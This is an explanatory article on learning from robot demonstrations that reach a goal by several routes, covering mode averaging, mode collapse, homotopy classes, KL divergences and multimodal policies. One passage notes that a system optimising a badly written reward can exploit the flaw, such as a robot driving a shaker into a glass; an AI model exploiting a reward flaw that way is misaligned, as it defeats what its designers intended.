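# Learning what a person wants from demonstrations that reach the goal in different ways

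## What does it mean to learn preferences from demonstrations with several valid solutions?

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task from examples of a person doing it. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to write down. People who do a task equally well often do it in different ways, sometimes because they want different things and sometimes only because the task has more than one good solution. The recordings can look much the same in either case, so a machine has to tell the two cases apart to learn what a person wants.

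### A pepper shaker and a glass

*Using Causal Analysis to Learn Specifications from Task Demonstrations* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes an experiment in which demonstrators held a robot arm carrying a pepper shaker and guided it from the bottom left of a table to the top right, past plates, bowls, cutlery and glasses. If the table held only one glass, midway along the straight line from start to goal, some people would steer the shaker past it on the left and others on the right, and both routes would reach the goal.

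A demonstration is one recorded run of a person doing the task or guiding the machine through it. Its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run. A state is the situation at one moment, such as where the shaker and the glass are, and an action is the next small movement. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states that no demonstration visited.

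A reward function is a numerical score for states or trajectories that stands for what the demonstrator prefers. It may depend on features, which are measured properties of a trajectory such as its length or its distance from the glass. A common simplification, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, also adopt, makes the reward a weighted sum of the features, so that each weight expresses how much its feature matters. Suppose a person scores a path as *w* times its closest distance to the middle of the glass, minus its length, both in centimetres. A large *w* describes someone careful of the glass and a small *w* someone in a hurry. With start and goal a metre apart, four illustrative paths score like this:

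| Path | Length | Closest distance | Score if careful (*w* = 2) | Score if hurried (*w* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, on the left | 114 | 25 | −64 | −101.5 |
| Wide, on the right | 114 | 25 | −64 | −101.5 |
| Close, on the left | 102 | 8 | −86 | −98 |
| Close, on the right | 102 | 8 | −86 | −98 |

The careful person prefers a wide path to a close one by 22 points, while the hurried person prefers the close path by 3.5 points. Both are indifferent between left and right.

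### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

There are two main ways to learn from such recordings. The first, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to train a policy that predicts the demonstrator's action from the situation. An engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a model such as a neural network and a measure of the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, and adjusts the model until the gap is small. In the shaker example, the model takes the positions of the shaker and glass as input and predicts the next movement. The procedure does not represent why the demonstrator moved that way.

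Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that explains the demonstrated behaviour. It is the inverse of reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the weights of the reward to fit the demonstrations better and computing the policy that does best under the new weights, until the weights settle.

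Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a robot that must cross a city quickly and learns from an expert's routes. Behavioural cloning may learn that the expert turns right at a certain junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never reached. IRL may learn that the expert favours roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, a preference that applies anywhere in the city. Similarly, if someone moves the glass on the table, a planner can use the learned reward to work out a new path, whereas a cloned policy has only its fit to the old scenes.

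However, IRL requires more computation than cloning, and it depends on somebody having supplied the right features. If no feature registers the glass, no setting of the weights can represent care for it. With cloning, small errors carry the shaker to positions that no demonstrator visited, where the predictions get worse and the errors build up. This can happen even if every demonstrator passes on the left. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish this drift from the averaging of distinct strategies, a distinction that is also worth making when diagnosing a failed policy.

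Because IRL tries to infer the purpose behind behaviour, researchers in AI safety have proposed it as a way for machines to learn human values, which are difficult to write down. Reward design is hard in practice, as Gammelli and colleagues point out, and a system that optimises a badly written reward can exploit the flaw. A robot rewarded only for short paths, for example, would drive the shaker straight into the glass. People also don't state everything they care about. Someone giving instructions might say "put the pepper back next to the salt" and never mention the glass, yet demonstrate a path that bends around it. Angelov and colleagues note that demonstrators carry over preferences from unrelated tasks without ever stating them. Behaviour can therefore provide evidence that instructions leave out, although behaviour that fits one reward function usually fits many others too.

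### Modes and behaviour types

When plotted on the table, the demonstrations form two groups, one on each side of the glass. Each group is a mode, meaning a set of similar valid solutions separated from other such sets by solutions that are invalid or that nobody showed. Roboticists call such data "multimodal", which is unrelated to the word's other use for data that mixes text, images and sound.

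Modes also occur outside navigation. Gao and colleagues describe a cup that one person grasps by the handle and another by the rim, where a grip halfway between can fail. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) says modes may arise because the task allows several goals in any order or because demonstrators take different paths to the same goal.

A behaviour type is a group of demonstrations that express the same preferences, so types can group the data differently from modes. The careful person in the table above scores the two wide paths equally, so in ten runs that person might go left six times and right four, which gives one type with two modes. The careful person and the hurried person might also both pass on the left, the first at about 25 centimetres from the glass and the second at about 8. Real runs scatter, and if the left-hand demonstrations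 fill the range between those distances, they form a single mode that contains two types. Angelov and colleagues defined their types (careful, normal and aggressive) by which objects each one avoids, regardless of the side on which it passes them.

The number of different routes therefore does not show how many preferences are behind them. The side can still matter to someone, for example because there is an open laptop on the right of the table. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues give their model of pedestrians a feature for the side on which people pass each other, so that it can learn a cultural habit of keeping to one side. But establishing such a preference takes more evidence than the existence of two bundles.

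### When two paths count as different routes

No two recordings coincide exactly, but we would still call two left-hand paths a centimetre apart the same route. Topology gives a more precise definition. In *Topological Constraints in Search-based Robot Path Planning*, Bhattacharya, Likhachev and Kumar place two trajectories with the same start and goal in the same homotopy class if one can bend continuously into the other without crossing an obstacle. The trajectories are like elastic strings on the table with their ends pinned at the start and goal. A string to the left of the glass can slide into the shape of any other simple left-hand path, but the glass stops it from reaching the right.

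*Efficient Computation of a Continuous Topological Model of the Configuration Space* (2025) gives the condition in symbols. Let *X* be the part of the tabletop outside the obstacles, *a* the start and *b* the goal, and let γ₁(*s*) and γ₂(*s*) be two paths in *X*, with *s* running from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. The paths belong to the same class exactly when there is a continuous function *H*(*s*, *t*) with values in *X*, for *t* from 0 to 1, such that

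- *H*(*s*, 0) = γ₁(*s*) and *H*(*s*, 1) = γ₂(*s*) for every *s*;
- *H*(0, *t*) = *a* and *H*(1, *t*) = *b* for every *t*.

Here *t* measures how far the bending has gone. Each value of *t* gives a complete path from start to goal, and none of these paths can touch the glass because *X* excludes it.

The classes depend on what *X* leaves out, which is partly a modelling decision. If the arm may lift the shaker over the glass, a path on the left can be shifted up over the glass and down to the right, so the two routes belong to one class. Angelov and colleagues ruled this out by keeping all motion in a plane above the table. Kretzschmar and colleagues note that the number of classes grows exponentially with the number of obstacles and moving agents. Two obstacles side by side already leave three ways forward, as Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal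 Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*.

Searching for a deformation directly is slow, so planners compute a label for each path and compare the labels. The usual label is the winding angle, which Kretzschmar and colleagues adopt from *Efficiently finding optimal winding-constrained loops in the plane* by Vernaza, Narayanan and Likhachev. A line from any fixed point inside the glass to the shaker turns as the shaker moves. The winding angle is the sum of these turns from start to goal, with clockwise turns counted as negative.

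Suppose the start is due west of the glass and the goal is due east. Left is north for a shaker travelling east, so on a left-hand path the line from the glass to the shaker swings from west through north to east, which is half a turn clockwise, or −180 degrees. On a right-hand path, it swings through south, for a total of +180 degrees. The wide and close left-hand paths both total −180 degrees, as does a wobbly one, because its backward swings cancel. The start and goal fix the line's first and last directions, so two totals can differ only by whole turns, which a gentle bend in the path cannot produce. Only a path that circles the glass before moving on gets a further label, such as −540 degrees.

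De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024), in *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, apply the same idea to robots among pedestrians, where the obstacles also move. They add up the changes in the direction from the robot to the pedestrian and divide the total by a full turn. The sign of the result, called the winding number, shows on which side the robot passes the pedestrian.

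With several obstacles, each path gets one angle per obstacle, and Kretzschmar and colleagues use the list of angles to identify the path's class. They say the list identifies the class completely, which is slightly too strong. Bhattacharya and colleagues, using a closely related signature, show that paths in the same class always share a signature, but that two paths weaving around a pair of obstacles can also share one when neither can be bent into the other without crossing an obstacle. This happens because the total angles record how often a path winds around each obstacle, but not in what order. Bhattacharya and colleagues consider the problem harmless for most practical planning, and it does not arise with a single glass.

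Many differences between demonstrations don't change their homotopy class. Kretzschmar and colleagues separate the discrete decision, left or right, from continuous ones such as speed, acceleration and distance from obstacles, which they measure with separate features. Their feature for static obstacles adds up the inverse square of the distance to the nearest obstacle along the path, so a close pass is penalized far more than a wide one. They also assume that the weights on these continuous features are the same in every homotopy class, so the same preferences about speed and clearance apply to every route. The careful person and the hurried person differ in these continuous quantities, so sorting their demonstrations by homotopy class would identify the routes but miss the difference between the people.

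A homotopy class is also not quite the same as a mode, because one class can contain several. If the left-hand demonstrations all kept either 8 or 25 centimetres from the glass, they would form two modes in one class.

### Mode averaging and mode collapse

Angelov and colleagues warn of two errors that a naive statistical treatment of such data can make. One is mode averaging, which produces a solution between the demonstrated modes. The glass stands halfway between the left-hand and right-hand paths, so averaging them gives a path into the glass, which nobody demonstrated or would accept. Peng and colleagues describe the same failure in a walking robot's navigation task, where the mean of a left and a right detour points into the obstacle.

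Mode collapse occurs when a policy reproduces only one of the demonstrated modes. For example, the arm always goes left, although half the demonstrators went right. This is harder to notice, because every run still succeeds. It becomes a problem when someone pushes the glass towards the left edge of the table and blocks that route, or when an engineer sees that the policy never goes right and concludes that the demonstrators preferred going left.

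## Why does averaging the demonstrations produce something nobody wanted?

Behavioural cloning usually trains a policy to minimise the squared difference between the action it predicts and the one demonstrated. When people act differently in the same situation, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of their actions, so the policy learns to average them, even though the engineer rarely intends this.

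### The prediction with the least squared error

Take one situation *s*, such as the shaker at its starting point with the glass ahead, and suppose for simplicity that an action is a single number *a*. The policy has to give one prediction *y* for this situation. Let *m* be the conditional mean, which is the average of the actions that demonstrators took in *s*. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, finds the best prediction by adding and subtracting *m* inside the square:

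(*y* − *a*)² = (*y* − *m*)² + 2(*y* − *m*)(*m* − *a*) + (*m* − *a*)²

Now average both sides over the demonstrated actions. The first term on the right stays as it is, because *y* and *m* are fixed numbers. The middle term disappears, because *m* − *a* averages to zero. The last term becomes the variance of the actions, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. This leaves

average of (*y* − *a*)² = (*y* − *m*)² + Var(*a* | *s*)

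The variance does not depend on *y*, so the policy can reduce only the first term, which reaches zero when *y* = *m*. The same argument applies to every situation and to each component of an action, so a policy flexible enough to fit each situation separately returns the conditional mean everywhere. The derivation does not require that anyone ever took the action *m*, or that *m* is safe.

Some engineers instead train the policy to output a probability distribution over actions, and choose the parameters under which the demonstrations are most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood. If the distribution is a single Gaussian (a bell curve) with centre *y* and width *σ*, the density of a demonstrated action is

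*p*(*a* | *s*) = exp(−(*y* − *a*)² / 2*σ*²) / (*σ*√(2π))

Maximising the probability of the demonstrations means minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of these densities. Each demonstration contributes (*y* − *a*)² / (2*σ*²) + ln *σ*, plus a constant. For any *σ*, the centre *a* that minimises this sum also minimises the total squared error, so it is again *m*. The best *σ*² is then the variance around *m*.

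Bishop points out that least squares can be used on data that isn't Gaussian, but the result is the same as for Gaussian data with the same mean and variance. Two tight bundles of paths with a gap between them therefore give the same fitted curve as one broad bundle centred on the gap.

### Passing the glass on the left or the right

Suppose a bulky gripper now holds the shaker, so its centre must pass at least 0.15 metres from the middle of the glass. Every demonstrator leaves 0.30 metres, some passing on the left (+0.30) and some on the right (−0.30). The policy predicts where to cross the line through the glass.

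| Demonstrators on the left / right | Mean (m) | Squared error of the mean | Squared error of always passing at +0.30 | Result of following the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 | Collision |
| 70% / 30% | 0.12 | 0.076 | 0.108 | Collision |
| 80% / 20% | 0.18 | 0.058 | 0.072 | Clears the glass by 0.03 |

When the demonstrations split evenly between left and right, their mean is the middle of the glass. Every demonstration lies 0.30 metres from that point, so a policy that aims there has a mean squared error of 0.09. A policy that always passes on the left matches half the demonstrations exactly and misses the other half by 0.60 metres, so its mean squared error is half of 0.36, or 0.18. Training therefore favours driving into the glass, which has half the error of either route that people showed. Random draws from the fitted Gaussian would still collide about 38%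 of the time, because it is centred on the glass with a standard deviation of 0.30 metres.

With a 70/30 split, the mean is 0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.12 metres, which is still 3 centimetres too close. If a share *p* of the demonstrators pass on the left, the mean is 0.30 × (2*p* − 1) metres, so the policy hits the glass whenever *p* is between 25% and 75%.

The 80/20 split is more deceptive because the policy clears the glass and would pass a test of task success. However, it stays only 60% as far from the glass as each demonstrator did. The gripper needs 15 centimetres of clearance. The demonstrators left another 15 beyond that, and the policy leaves only 3. Anyone who inferred the demonstrators' preferences from this policy would conclude that they cared much less about the glass than any of them did. The error also has nothing to do with how careful they were. If one of the right-hand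 demonstrators switched to the left, the policy would stay further from the glass, even though nobody had become more cautious. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) treats the success of an averaged action as a lucky fit with the task's constraints, not as faithful imitation.

Most policies predict a series of small movements instead of a single crossing point, so averaging causes failures where the routes split. At the start, half the demonstrators steer left and half steer right, so the mean goes straight ahead. Once the shaker is well to the left, all the recordings from nearby positions continue on the left, and so does their mean. A small accidental push to one side early in the run can therefore prevent the failure.

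A policy that fixes the whole path in advance cannot correct it along the way. Datres and colleagues tested this in four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. Each policy received one image of the scene and had to predict all 60 movements without looking again. Ordinary regression, which gives one prediction per situation, produced an invalid average path in all four tasks and never succeeded. It also succeeded 0% of the time on a physical surgical robot that had to grasp tissue in either of two ways.

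### When averaging is harmless

Averaging cannot produce an unacceptable action if the set of acceptable actions is convex. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. In symbols, if *a* and *b* are acceptable, then so is *λa* + (1 − *λ*)*b* for every *λ* from 0 to 1. Any weighted average of any number of acceptable actions is then also acceptable.

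In the example, a crossing point is acceptable at +0.15 or more, or at −0.15 or less. This set is not convex, since it contains +0.30 and −0.30 but not their mean, 0. If the table's edge ruled out the right-hand side, the remaining points, from +0.15 upwards, would form a convex set, and averaging would be useful. Ten people aiming for 0.30 metres might pass anywhere from 0.26 to 0.34 because their hands are unsteady, and the mean would cancel most of that unsteadiness. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), which concerns policies for driving, also describes squared error as appropriate when the demonstrated actions concentrate around a single mode.

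Averaging is always safe when the set of acceptable solutions is convex, but it can also be safe when the set is not, as the 80/20 split shows. Two solutions in the same homotopy class can still have an unsafe average. If the arm may lift the shaker, the left and right routes share a class because one can be continuously deformed into the other by passing over the glass. Their average still runs through the glass because averaging follows a straight line between the two routes.

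Convexity also depends on how the engineer represents the action. Compass headings of 350 and 10 degrees both point almost due north, but their numerical average is 180 degrees, due south. An engineer can avoid this by averaging the corresponding arrows instead of the angles. For the shaker, the engineer can similarly have the policy predict the category "left" or "right". With left coded as 1 and right as 0, the conditional mean is the probability that a demonstrator goes left. Bishop notes that averages are optimal in this sense for classification problems, although they can be badly wrong for continuous quantities.

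An average that is acceptable for the task can still suit none of the demonstrators. If both people go left and the gripper is not the bulky one, the mean of the hurried person's 8 centimetres and the careful person's 25 is 16.5. That distance is safe, but it is closer than the careful person wants and makes the route longer than the hurried person wants. Averaging features or rewards instead of actions has its own difficulties.

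How often robot data contains incompatible choices like the one at the glass is an empirical question, and averaging does not always hurt. In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026), replacing a single sampled action sequence with the mean of 16 did not lower a trained policy's average success across 24 tasks.

### Why more data or a larger network does not help

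Engineers often respond to a failing policy by collecting more demonstrations or enlarging the network. The formula for the squared error shows why neither fixes this failure. More data gives a better estimate of the average, *m*, and a larger network can bring *y* closer to *m*. Bishop derives the result for unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, so the failure is not caused by too little data or too small a network.

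More data can make the problem worse. Suppose each demonstrator is equally likely to go left or right. With ten demonstrators, there is about an 11% chance that eight or more choose the same side, which is uneven enough for the mean to clear the glass. With a thousand demonstrators, a split that uneven almost never happens, so the policy hits the glass almost every time.

*Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the remaining variance into two sources: variation within each mode, such as unsteady hands, and variation between modes, such as left against right. If individual runs scatter around ±0.30 metres with a standard deviation of 0.03 metres, the variance within the modes is 0.0009 and the variance between them is 0.09. About 99% of the error that training cannot remove then comes from the choice of side. Lei and colleagues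 use this distinction to argue for choosing a mode first and working out the details of the movement afterwards.

Giving the policy more information about the situation can help even when more demonstrations do not. If people go left only when a laptop is on the right, and the policy's input includes the laptop, then scenes with and without the laptop have separate averages. But if the choice depends on a habit or preference that the recordings don't include, the demonstrations still conflict.

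Switching the loss to absolute error may not be enough either, because the prediction that minimises it is the median. With an even split, every crossing point from −0.30 to +0.30 has the same average absolute error, 0.30 metres, so minimising it does not steer the policy away from the glass. With a 70/30 split, the median is +0.30, which is a valid route, but the policy loses the other one. The regression policy in the experiments by Datres and colleagues failed on all four navigation tasks, even though it probably minimised absolute error, the loss they give for their other deterministic decoders.

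*Diffusion-2BC* notes that, in practice, a finite network trained with squared error sometimes settles on one of the modes instead of the mean. The policy then avoids the collision because training did not reach the lowest possible error.

### The arm that reaches one point in two ways

Researchers met this problem in the early 1990s while teaching robot arms to reach. Calculating the hand's position from the joint angles is called forward kinematics, and it has exactly one answer. A controller has to do the inverse, finding joint angles that put the hand in a desired position, and there may be several answers. According to *Solving inverse problems using an EM approach to density estimation* (Ghahramani, 1994), Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart showed in 1992 that a non-convex set of solutions puts a lower limit on the error of any method that fits the joint angles directly by least squares.

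Jordan and Rumelhart's remedy was to measure the error in the hand's position. The learner first builds a model that predicts the hand's position from the joint angles. It then proposes angles for a desired position, uses the model to predict how far the hand would miss, and corrects the angles to reduce the miss. The error is zero for any set of angles that reaches the target, but not for an average that misses it. This works for reaching because the desired outcome is known. With the shaker, someone would first have to say how much a near miss matters, which is one of the things the demonstrations are supposed to reveal.

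Ghahramani tried a different approach on a simulated arm with three joints and a total length of 2.5 units. A network trained by least squares on 1,000 examples missed by 1.211 units (root mean square), almost half the length of the arm. Trying other network sizes and training settings made no qualitative difference. Ghahramani then fitted a mixture of 60 Gaussians to the joint distribution of positions and angles, and extracted an answer from it in three ways:

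- the mean of all the possible angles for the desired position, which missed by 1.128 units;
- a random draw from the possible angles, which missed by 0.247;
- the mean within the single most probable Gaussian, which missed by 0.134.

The fitted mixture was the same each time, so most of the first error came from averaging. The information needed to reach the target was already in the model.

The same pattern appeared when Ghahramani estimated tongue positions from vowel sounds. Symmetries in the vocal tract mean that several positions can produce the same sound. Averaging gave a mean error of about 170 hertz in the reproduced sound, compared with 16 hertz when using the most probable Gaussian. In a third problem, a learner had to locate two objects in a room from sensor readings, but each training example gave the position of only one. Ordinary regression would report a single object somewhere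 between them. The missing information has the same effect as a demonstrator's unrecorded reason for passing on one side.

Bishop isolated the problem with 1,000 points in which one variable, *x*, was a wavy function of another, *t*, plus noise. A network with five hidden units predicted *x* from *t* very well. When Bishop used the same data to predict *t* from *x*, even the best of several carefully tuned networks fitted poorly, because some values of *x* correspond to three values of *t*.

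Bishop's second example was an arm with an upper part 0.8 units long and a forearm of 0.2 units, which can reach many points with its elbow either up or down. To reach a target 0.92 units from the shoulder, in a direction of 45 degrees, the arm can hold the upper part at about 34 degrees and bend the forearm 60 degrees anticlockwise, or hold the upper part at about 56 degrees and bend the forearm 60 degrees clockwise. Averaging the two settings puts the upper part at 45 degrees and removes the bend. The straight arm points in the right direction but extends 1.0 unit, so the hand overshoots the target by 0.08 units.

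Bishop's least-squares networks made this error. Wherever both elbow positions were possible, they put the hand at the outer edge of the arm's reach. Networks with 5 to 30 hidden units performed about equally badly, and the best had a root-mean-square error of 0.0578 units over 1,000 test points. The consequences can be worse in robots with more joints. Peters and Schaal warn that a learner faced with a non-convex set of solutions may command a humanoid robot towards physically impossible configurations.

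Bishop's mixture density network replaces the single Gaussian with several. For each input, the network outputs the centre, width and probability of every Gaussian, and training by maximum likelihood can place one on each group of solutions. With two Gaussians, the arm's error fell to 0.0053 units, about a tenth of the earlier figure. To get this improvement, the controller has to use one of the Gaussians, for example by moving to the centre of the most probable one, because the mixture's mean is the same conditional average that least squares gives.

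## When does a learner keep only one of the demonstrated routes?

A policy that outputs a single bell curve of actions has only one peak, so it cannot represent a separate route on each side of the glass. Whether the curve spreads across the gap between the routes or settles on one side depends on the error measure the engineer chooses. More flexible policies can represent both routes, but they often lose one during training.

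### Forward and reverse divergence

Let *p*(*a*) be the distribution of actions that people demonstrated in some situation, and *q*(*a*) the policy's distribution in the same situation. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two. It has two versions, depending on which distribution supplies the average:

- forward: KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) ln [*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)]
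- reverse: KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*a*) ln [*q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*)]

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. Both versions are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

The forward divergence averages over what people did, so it becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to something they demonstrated. The policy therefore has to cover every route. The reverse divergence averages over what the policy does. It becomes very large if the policy often does something that nobody demonstrated, but leaving a route out adds little to it.

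Maximum likelihood, the usual training method for behavioural cloning, minimises the forward divergence. This is because the divergence equals the expected negative log-likelihood plus Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*), which does not depend on the policy.

Take the bulky gripper again. Half the demonstrators pass the glass at +0.30 metres and half at −0.30, and individual runs scatter around those points with a standard deviation of 0.03. Consider two Gaussians that a policy might use:

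| Fitted Gaussian | Forward divergence (nats) | Reverse divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the glass, standard deviation 0.30 | 1.6 | 18.2 |
| Centred on the left-hand route, standard deviation 0.03 | 99.3 | 0.69 |

The forward divergence is much lower for the Gaussian centred on the glass, because the narrow Gaussian gives almost no probability to the right-hand demonstrations, which lie 20 standard deviations from its centre. The reverse divergence is just as clearly lower for the narrow Gaussian. Where its density is appreciable, it is twice that of the demonstrated distribution, so the reverse divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even though the policy leaves out half the demonstrators.

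A narrow Gaussian on the right would score the same, so the starting point of training determines which side the learner keeps. With a 70/30 split, the reverse divergence is 0.36 nats for a Gaussian on the majority's side and 1.20 for one on the minority's, so the best single Gaussian leaves out the 30% entirely.

A policy fitted with the reverse divergence can keep all the demonstrated routes if it is flexible enough to represent them. For example, a mixture of two narrow Gaussians, one on each side, brings both the forward and reverse divergences to zero. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023) says that the forward fit averages over modes that the model cannot represent, while the reverse fit ignores them. *Inferring Versatile Behavior from Demonstrations by Matching Geometric Descriptors* (2022) uses the reverse divergence to learn varied behaviour with a model flexible enough to represent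 it.

### The argument for keeping one route

If a policy can't reproduce every demonstrated route accurately, it may be better for it to keep only one. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) argues that imitating any one of the demonstrated modes is enough for many tasks. In its example, a vehicle must avoid a tree, and demonstrators swerved left and right equally often. A policy that always turns left doesn't reproduce the full range of demonstrations, but it predictably follows a path that somebody has already driven, whereas a policy that covers both sides and the space between them often hits the tree. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also favours the reverse divergence, accepting less variety to keep behaviour close to the demonstrations.

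Ke and colleagues tested the argument on two problems small enough to calculate exactly. In one, a demonstrator chooses actions *a* and *b* with equal probability and never chooses *c*. The learner must adopt one of three policies: always *a*, always *b*, or a random mixture that includes *c*. With their default settings, the mixture picks *c* 44% of the time. A learner that minimizes the forward divergence still adopts the mixture, because each of the other policies gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator takes. Minimizing the reverse divergence instead leads the learner to always choose *a* or always choose *b*.

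They also tried the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. This divergence also selected the mixture, but by a small margin (0.18 against 0.22 nats, calculated from the stated probabilities). It underlies generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

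Ke and colleagues' other problem was a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the middle and demonstrations that went around it on either side. They enumerated every possible policy. Minimizing the reverse divergence gave a policy that followed one of the demonstrated routes, while minimizing the forward or Jensen-Shannon divergence gave one that interpolated between them. Training by gradual improvement produced the same pattern as enumeration.

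When Ke and colleagues set the noise parameter high in the first problem, a single action no longer gave the lowest reverse divergence. But by their definition, the mixture then rarely picks *c* and comes close to the demonstrator's even split, so the mixture is no longer a bad choice.

These results confirm what the formulas imply, but they don't show how well the method works on a robot. Ke and colleagues also ran larger simulations of walking and reaching, in which their method matched GAIL on three tasks and beat it on three others. However, the demonstrations there had only one mode, and both methods needed some of the true reward mixed into the training signal to converge reliably.

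The reverse divergence is also harder to use. It is averaged over the learner's own behaviour, so the learner has to act during training, whereas behavioural cloning needs only the recordings. The learner must also estimate how likely the demonstrator would have been to take the same actions, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that a good estimate may require exponentially many samples.

### What a single route leaves out

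A policy that keeps only one route has no alternative if that route is blocked. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* for cases where obstacles, workspace boundaries or the placement of objects change. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) adds the case where a planner uses the policy as one of many skills and a constraint becomes known only after the robot has started work.

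The policy also loses information about what people wanted. Ke and colleagues begin with demonstrators who have no clear preference between the routes, for whom this loss is harmless. They then extend the argument to demonstrators who differ in skill and preferences, but the argument is weaker there. For example, if everyone passes on the left, a single Gaussian fitted by reverse divergence may match the hurried people's 8 centimetres, and the careful people would object to that.

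The route a learner keeps is also poor evidence of how the group's choices were divided. If 70% of the demonstrators went left, the learned policy may go left every time, and it then looks just like a policy trained on people who all went left.

### How a policy can represent several routes

Roboticists have developed several kinds of policy that can hold more than one route at once.

A policy can output a mixture of Gaussians, as Bishop's network did for the two-jointed arm. The Behavior Transformer, which Shafiullah and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns part of the problem into classification. It groups the demonstrated actions into clusters, then predicts a probability for each cluster and a small offset from the cluster's centre to restore the precision lost in grouping. At the glass, it can give the "steer left" and "steer right" clusters 50% each, choose one at random and add that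 cluster's offset. Averaging does not harm the probabilities, for the reason Bishop gave about classification.

Implicit Behavioral Cloning, from Florence and colleagues, trains a network to assign an energy to each pair of situation and action, which is low when the action resembles the demonstrations. Steering left and steering right can both have low energy while steering straight ahead has high energy. The method is slower because the robot has to search for a low-energy action every time it moves.

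Latent-variable policies add a hidden code to the input. The robot draws a code at random before it acts, and one code can make it go left and another right.

Diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into actions. During training, a diffusion policy learns to remove noise added to demonstrated actions. To act, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. A flow policy instead learns to predict the velocity *a* − *u* at the point (1 − *t*)*u* + *ta*, where *u* is a noise sample, *a* is a demonstrated action, and *t* is between 0 and 1. To act, it starts from a noise sample and follows the predicted velocities from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1. With either policy, some starting noise should lead left and some right.

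### Why these policies still lose routes

A learner may keep only one route partly because of what the demonstrations record. Two people rarely move the shaker through exactly the same position, so the data usually pairs each observation with only one action. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* points out that expressive networks trained for long enough on datasets of this size nearly memorise them. A policy that has memorised one action per observation is unlikely to produce another, so the paper treats low diversity as the expected outcome. A more informative dataset would record several alternative actions for some of the observations.

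Datres and colleagues studied two further causes, one in latent-variable policies and one in policies that transform noise.

#### A code that carries too little information

During training, a latent-variable policy has an encoder that looks at the situation *s* and the demonstrated action *a* and produces a code *z*. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the action from *s* and *z*. When the robot acts on its own, there is no demonstrated action to encode, so it draws *z* from a fixed or learned distribution called the prior. To keep the training codes similar to the ones the robot will draw later, engineers commonly minimise

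reconstruction error + *β* × average KL(*q*(*z* | *a*, *s*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *s*))

Here *q* is the encoder's distribution, *p* is the prior, and the regularisation weight *β* sets how much the similarity matters.

The penalty works against the purpose of the code. If the codes for left-hand and right-hand demonstrations both look like ordinary draws from the prior, the decoder cannot determine which route to reconstruct. Datres and colleagues show that the average penalty is at least as large as the information the code carries about the action, beyond what the situation already reveals. To identify one of *K* equally common routes without error, the code must carry at least ln *K* nats, which is 0.69 for two routes and 2.77 for sixteen.

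If the decoder may reconstruct the wrong route in a share *ρ* of cases, the minimum for equally common routes falls to

ln *K* − *H*(*ρ*) − *ρ* ln(*K* − 1), where *H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* ln *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) ln(1 − *ρ*)

For two routes and a 10% error rate, this is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The proof uses the fact that the decoder gets information about the demonstrated action only through the code, so later processing cannot restore anything the code lacks.

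This puts a ceiling on *β*. If the policy ignores its code, the penalty is zero and some reconstruction error *C* remains. The best solution's total loss cannot exceed *C*, so *β* times its penalty is at most *C*, and its code carries at most *C*/*β* nats. In a two-route task, Datres and colleagues measured *C* as 0.459. Reconstructing the right route 90% of the time takes at least 0.368 nats, so it is impossible when *β* is above 0.459 / 0.368, or about 1.25. For a four-route task, the ceiling was 0.365.

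A *β* below the ceiling can still be too high, as their tests show:

| *β* | Success with two routes | Success with four routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 77% | 92% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

In the four-route task, the code already carried no information at *β* = 0.04, about a ninth of the ceiling. The lower success at *β* = 0.001 in the two-route task probably reflects the opposite problem, in which the codes drawn at deployment no longer resemble the training codes. Datres and colleagues note that ACT, a popular latent-variable policy, uses *β* = 10 by default, which they expect to produce policies with a single mode. The exact ceiling depends on the task, but 10 is eight times the ceiling they found for two routes.

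A policy that ignores its code makes one prediction per situation, as ordinary regression does, so the zeros in the table look like mode averaging, the less safe of the two errors. But the outcome can be milder, as it was for a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in either of two ways. One latent-variable policy learned a single valid grasp and usually succeeded.

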